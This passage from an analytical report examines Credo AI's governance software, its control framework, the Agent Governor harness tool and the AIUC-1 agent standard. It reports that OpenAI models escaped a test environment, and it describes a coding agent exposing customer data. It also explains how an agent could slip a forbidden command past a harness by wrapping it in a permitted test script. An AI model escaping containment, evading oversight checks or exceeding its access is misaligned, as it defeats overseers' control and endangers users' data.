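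By late 2026 Credo AI's pitch had shifted again, towards the risks of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Its September announcement about a private standard for agents began with OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped their test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, the invitation to Credo AI's October conference, told customers that governance "isn't the tax on agentic AI".

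Credo AI still addressed regulation. After the EU postponed its deadlines, the company published a free guide, *The EU AI Omnibus, explained*, in which it said that the amendments were "not a rollback" and that "not a single core obligation changed". This fairly describes the main duties for high-risk systems, which still include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but it gives too little weight to the simpler documentation and the weaker training duty. Credo AI also correctly reminded customers that some rules had taken effect on time, including transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models, both from 2 August 2026.

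### The demand that remains

Several reasons to buy governance software do not depend on the postponed deadlines. New York City's hiring law still applies, and Credo AI also advertises help with a separate 2021 Colorado law against unfair discrimination by insurers. Large customers can also set their own requirements. AdeptID shows its compliance reports to employers' purchasing departments, which can help it win contracts even while the EU's high-risk rules are on hold.

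State law can also give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The company would need to show what it had checked and when. A governance platform's dated records are well suited to this, although a court could still find the checks inadequate. The defence is narrower than Colorado's original one appeared to be, because the Texas law mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate. Most companies that want a fair hiring tool are therefore unlikely to need it.

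Surveys suggest that many organisations are dissatisfied with their AI governance. In a Cisco study reported in CIO's *The struggle for good AI governance is real* (2026), three-quarters of organisations had a dedicated process for governing AI, but only 12% called their efforts mature and 93% planned to invest more. Cisco sells security products and is a Credo AI customer, so it has an interest in the finding. Organisations can also spend the extra money on staff, lawyers or software they already own.

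Credo AI has published no revenue figures that would show how the legal changes affected its sales. Investors are still backing the wider market. WhiteMatter, which sells software for controlling AI agents, raised $20 million in November 2026 (Bacudo, 2026, *WhiteMatter raises USD $20 million to govern AI agents*). Its case to investors differed from Frederick's in 2024. WhiteMatter argued that companies need new software because older security tools were not designed for agents that act independently across several systems, a problem companies face whatever happens to the EU's deadlines.

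## The control library and software for AI agents, 2025–2026

Software built around one law must be updated whenever that law changes. To reduce that work, Credo AI keeps a shared library of controls, which are actions or processes that reduce a risk or meet a legal duty. It links each control to the laws and risks it helps with, so the same work can count towards several of them. Three employees described the method in March 2025 in *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025).

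### How the Unified Control Framework works

The Unified Control Framework (UCF) has three parts:

- **Risk scenarios.** Each of about 50 scenarios describes one way an AI system could cause harm, such as exposing personal data. They fall into 15 types, including security, fairness and environmental harm.
- **Policy requirements.** Each one is a duty from a law or standard, restated in simple language with a citation to the original text.
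- **Controls.** The 42 controls include limiting who can use a system, testing it for fairness and training staff.

One control can reduce several risks and meet several requirements, and one risk or requirement can need several controls. A control links to about four risk scenarios on average, but the control for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, links to eight. A company selects the risks and laws that apply to a use case, then follows the links to a list of controls.

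For example, the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation. This duty passes through four steps:

1. Credo AI restates the duty as a policy requirement.
2. The requirement links to a control called "Establish AI system documentation framework".
3. The company turns the control into tasks, such as recording where the training data came from, and keeps the finished documents as evidence.
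4. Someone outside the framework, such as a regulator, judges whether the company has complied.

The same control also addresses the risks that nobody understands how a system is built and that users trust it too much or too little. It supports similar documentation duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and Colorado's 2024 AI Act.

The third step takes the most judgement because the controls are deliberately general, so each company has to choose specific tasks for its own system. For instance, New York City's hiring law links to a general control on fairness testing, but an employer also needs a task for calculating the impact ratio. The UCF includes default tasks for each control but no precise method for adapting them to a particular system, a problem that Eisenberg and colleagues left outside the scope of their paper.

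### How Credo AI built and tested it

The paper starts with lists of AI risks from MIT, NIST and IBM. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was used to group similar risks, and experts reviewed the results. Academic lists covered harm to society but often missed ordinary business problems, so the paper adds a category for operational risks, such as trouble connecting AI to older software.

They then wrote more than 100 controls, with at least one for every risk, and merged overlapping ones until 41 remained. They had Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o each draft guidance on how to carry out the controls, then combined the drafts by hand. One to three experts reviewed the guidance for each control.

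Most of this expert advice appears to have come from Credo AI's own staff. The researchers interviewed six employees of an unnamed AI governance company about the risks, and a seventh person joined the panel for the guidance. They later described their interviewees as colleagues, so the company was almost certainly Credo AI. Some customers' governance staff also took part in research sessions, but the researchers did not systematically survey people who do this work in large organisations.

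They tested the library against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since replaced, and reported that existing controls matched 13 of 14 requirements. The exception was a duty to disclose any discrimination a company finds in its high-risk system, so they added a 42nd control, for responding to incidents in general.

The methods section and the appendix both list only 12 requirements. The appendix also contains exactly 14 links between requirements and controls, one of them to the new control, so the higher count may be a mistaken count of links. By the lower count, the original library matched 11 of 12 requirements, and by either count it left one unmatched.

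The test is weak evidence that the framework saves work when several laws apply, which is its main intended benefit. The authors reported a full comparison with only one law and did not measure any work saved. They also wrote the requirements, the controls and the links themselves.

Broad controls are also easy to match. For example, Colorado's requirement to assess the impact of a high-risk system links to a control about effects on jobs, the economy, power and culture, although the law mainly addressed discrimination. The match works only if the company adds the law's details as tasks.

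### Its limits

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the UCF has no measure of how much risk a control removes. A company could therefore carry out all 42 controls without knowing how much of the likely harm it had prevented. They also acknowledged that nobody had independently assessed whether following the framework led to legal compliance. They wrote that using it "does not guarantee that enterprises meet their governance obligations" and that outside evaluation remained critical.

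They also admitted that some controls cover a whole field of expertise in one line. For example, one control is to check that an AI system stays aligned with human values and does not develop deceptive behaviour. This is an unsolved research problem, and few of Credo AI's customers could do it alone.

Later researchers have found the UCF useful but incomplete. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes it as the "most operationally mature governance artifact" known to its author, but warns that a company can link a control to the right law and name the person responsible without ever carrying it out. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), which concerns computerised transport systems, argues that control libraries of this kind assume a single enterprise with clear boundaries, which fits a bank better than a road network whose vehicles and equipment belong to different organisations. Both papers promote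 their own frameworks, but the warning about controls that are never carried out follows directly from the limits that Credo AI's authors had admitted.

### The product in 2026

The library has grown since the paper appeared. By June 2026, Credo AI's *AI Governance Insights Hub* offered free access to 166 laws, standards and other policies, 80 risks and 116 controls, although one counter on the page showed 166 controls. According to *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026), the Hub runs on a "Harmonized Controls Framework". This framework has the same basic structure as the UCF and appears to be its successor.

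The UCF presented its small number of controls as an advantage. The Hub has nearly three times as many, though far fewer than the 400-plus controls for generative AI that Credo AI added to its platform in 2024, which may have been narrower. Hub users can vote on whether a control works and rate how hard it is to implement. The votes partly make up for the lack of a measure of effectiveness, but they record opinions, not how many incidents a control prevented.

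Paying customers also have the Govern AI Assistant (GAIA), which became generally available in May 2026. An employee uploads a project plan, and GAIA drafts a description, answers the intake questionnaire and suggests risks and controls from the library. A person can edit, approve or reject each answer, according to *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)* (Aldana and Stewart, 2026). The announcement cites a Credo AI survey in which 45% of organisations lost 11 to 20 hours a week to manual intake, and one director's team had approved only six of more than 100 requests. GAIA could plausibly reduce that queue. But if a reviewer overlooks a mistake in the description, GAIA may suggest the wrong risks and controls.

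Shadow AI Discovery finds unapproved tools by connecting to a company's existing security software, then lists the AI tools in use and sorts them by risk. In *Shadow AI Discovery*, Kadapatti (2025) contrasted this with "simply restricting AI usage". Credo AI's *Join the Shadow AI Discovery Design Partner Program* gave the expected full release date as the last quarter of 2025, but the company was still recruiting customers for a private preview in mid-November.

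The Agent Registry extends the inventory to AI agents. It records what each agent can do, which data it can reach and how independently it acts. *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived* (Aldana, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that opens a live database to help with debugging and exposes customer information. The registry can alert staff to unauthorised access, and a separate monitoring module examines logs of agents' actions. However, in April 2026 Credo AI's product page, *Measurable Trust for Every AI System*, still listed enforcement through customers' development pipelines and network gateways as "planned".

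Most of the product therefore records information or advises people:

| Part | Main job | Can it stop an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI registry and approvals | Lists systems and records decisions | Only if staff wait for approval before release |
| Insights Hub | Explains laws, risks and controls | No |
| GAIA | Drafts forms and suggests controls | No |
| Shadow AI Discovery | Finds unapproved AI tools | No |
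| Agent Registry and monitoring | Lists agents, checks logs and alerts staff | Only if a person responds |
| Agent Governor | Checks an agent's actions before they happen | Yes, for one coding agent |

### Agent Governor

Credo AI released Agent Governor as a research preview on 14 July 2026. It works inside an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and controls its access to tools and data. Before the agent uses a tool, Agent Governor checks the action against a policy. It then allows the action, blocks it, sends it to a person for approval or gives the agent advice.

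*Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) described how the software would govern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it fixes a security bug. A customer can choose a permissive, balanced or strict policy. Under the balanced policy, the agent can read the code and run tests but cannot open the store of passwords and other credentials. Agent Governor blocks a destructive command and holds a risky new software component until a named person approves it. It records who started the session, which tool the agent tried to use, which policy version applied and the reason for each decision.

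The preview works only with Claude Code. According to Credo AI's *Agent Governor*, versions for Codex, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot are in development, and customers cannot yet write or upload their own policies. The preview also lacks the service guarantee that a company would expect for important work. The product page shows 39 blocked actions in 1,300 sessions, but it is unclear whether these are real results or sample data.

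Credo AI argues that an agent "cannot reason around a rule" in its harness. Such a rule is harder to evade than an instruction in a prompt, which an agent may misread or ignore. But the rule can block only the actions it detects. For example, an agent might put a forbidden command inside a script and run the script as a permitted test. Employees could also use an agent that the software does not cover.

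In *The Agentic Trust Moment*, Singh (2026) wrote that policies, dashboards and review gates suit ordinary AI applications but "just do not work for agents". If she is right, the registry and approval steps Credo AI already offered for agents are not enough. The product meant to fill that gap was still a research preview in late September.

### The AIUC-1 standard

Agent Governor enforces the policy a company chooses, but it does not provide an outside opinion on whether that policy is good enough. In September 2026 Credo AI added support for AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that relies on independent audits. The software is meant to help customers prepare for an audit and keep following the standard afterwards.

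The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. That July it announced $15 million in seed funding (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address problems such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to trick an agent. The audit firm Schellman says the standard is based on technical tests of a product's safeguards, and recommends it alongside ISO/IEC 42001. LRQA, an assurance company, says it turns principles from the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act into practical checks.

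An AIUC-1 certificate could therefore be better evidence about a particular agent than a report its owner prepared, but it does not prove legal compliance, and the standard is new. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the certificate's weight will depend on how the scheme is governed and whether the market accepts it. An insurer has reason to set strict rules, because it pays claims when there is damage, but it also benefits if many companies can pass. Acceptance is growing. Since June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has let certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its security registry.

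### Partners and competitors

Credo AI had more than 30 partners by July 2025, and many were also customers. Two of the largest, Microsoft and IBM, help it reach buyers but also compete with it.

Microsoft offers the platform through its online marketplace, where it is listed as *Enterprise AI Governance* with custom pricing on request. Credo AI has also connected the platform to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Governance staff receive guidance on what to test, and developers run the tests in their usual software. This integration restored some of the link to technical testing that Credo AI lost when it archived Lens.

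Microsoft sells Purview, which competes with Credo AI's governance software. In April 2026, three months before the Agent Governor preview, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free open-source software that enforces rules while agents run (Microsoft, 2026). The toolkit was designed to work with the frameworks developers already use.

IBM works with Credo AI on "Compliance Accelerators", which help IBM's customers follow AI rules. IBM also sells its own platform, watsonx.governance, which includes a library of regulations and tools for managing AI risk. Such partnerships give a small company access to large customers, but they become less secure as the partners improve their own products.

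Other agreements are less commercially significant so far. In February 2026 Credo AI signed a memorandum of understanding with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and said the two "will consider" governance frameworks, risk-monitoring tools and education programmes. The memorandum is evidence of interest but not of a sale. In April, Credo AI announced a more specific plan with the Coalition for Health AI to develop standard assessments of AI suppliers for health systems.

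Credo AI faces heavy competition. OneTrust, ServiceNow and SAP can add AI governance to software that large companies already use, while Holistic AI, Monitaur and Trustible specialise in it. Larger firms can also buy a specialist, as when AuditBoard, an audit software company, bought FairNow.

The research firm Gartner expects 75% of AI platforms to include governance features by 2027. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* presents this forecast as a sign that the market is maturing. But built-in features could also hurt Credo AI, because customers may not want to pay separately for what their AI platform already includes.

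### Analyst ratings

Forrester, another research firm, named Credo AI a Leader in its 2025 comparison of AI governance products and gave it the highest possible score on 12 criteria. Credo AI's product page described this as "100% Forrester Perfect Scores" without explaining the percentage. Monitaur, a competitor of Credo AI, was the only "Customer Favorite" in a Forrester comparison, according to Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader*.

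Gartner's assessment was more mixed. Its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, from June 2026, charted 13 vendors by their vision and their ability to execute it. Credo AI was a Visionary, which means that Gartner rated its vision more highly than its execution. IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo were Leaders. OneTrust, another Visionary, describes the chart as placing Credo AI below OneTrust, Airia and ModelOp, which indicates a lower score for execution.

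Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) assessed the same 13 vendors on features such as audit trails, evidence collection and ease of implementation. Holistic AI scored highest for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5. Credo AI has its longest record in that area but did not come first. Holistic AI also quotes Gartner as finding that few products met all the needs of large organisations.

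Gartner's definition of the market, published in Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, lists automatic enforcement while AI is running as a mandatory feature. Credo AI released the Agent Governor preview four weeks after the Magic Quadrant came out. The same site has too few customer reviews to show which product works best. Microsoft Purview had the most, with 11, and Credo AI was not among the 18 products with at least one review.

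These ratings can help a buyer find products with the right features or a supplier that seems able to deliver them. They do not measure whether customers' AI systems cause less harm after the software is installed. Gartner describes its findings as opinions. Measuring that reduction in harm would require comparing errors and incidents at similar organisations with and without the controls. Eisenberg and colleagues listed research on how effective controls are as future work.
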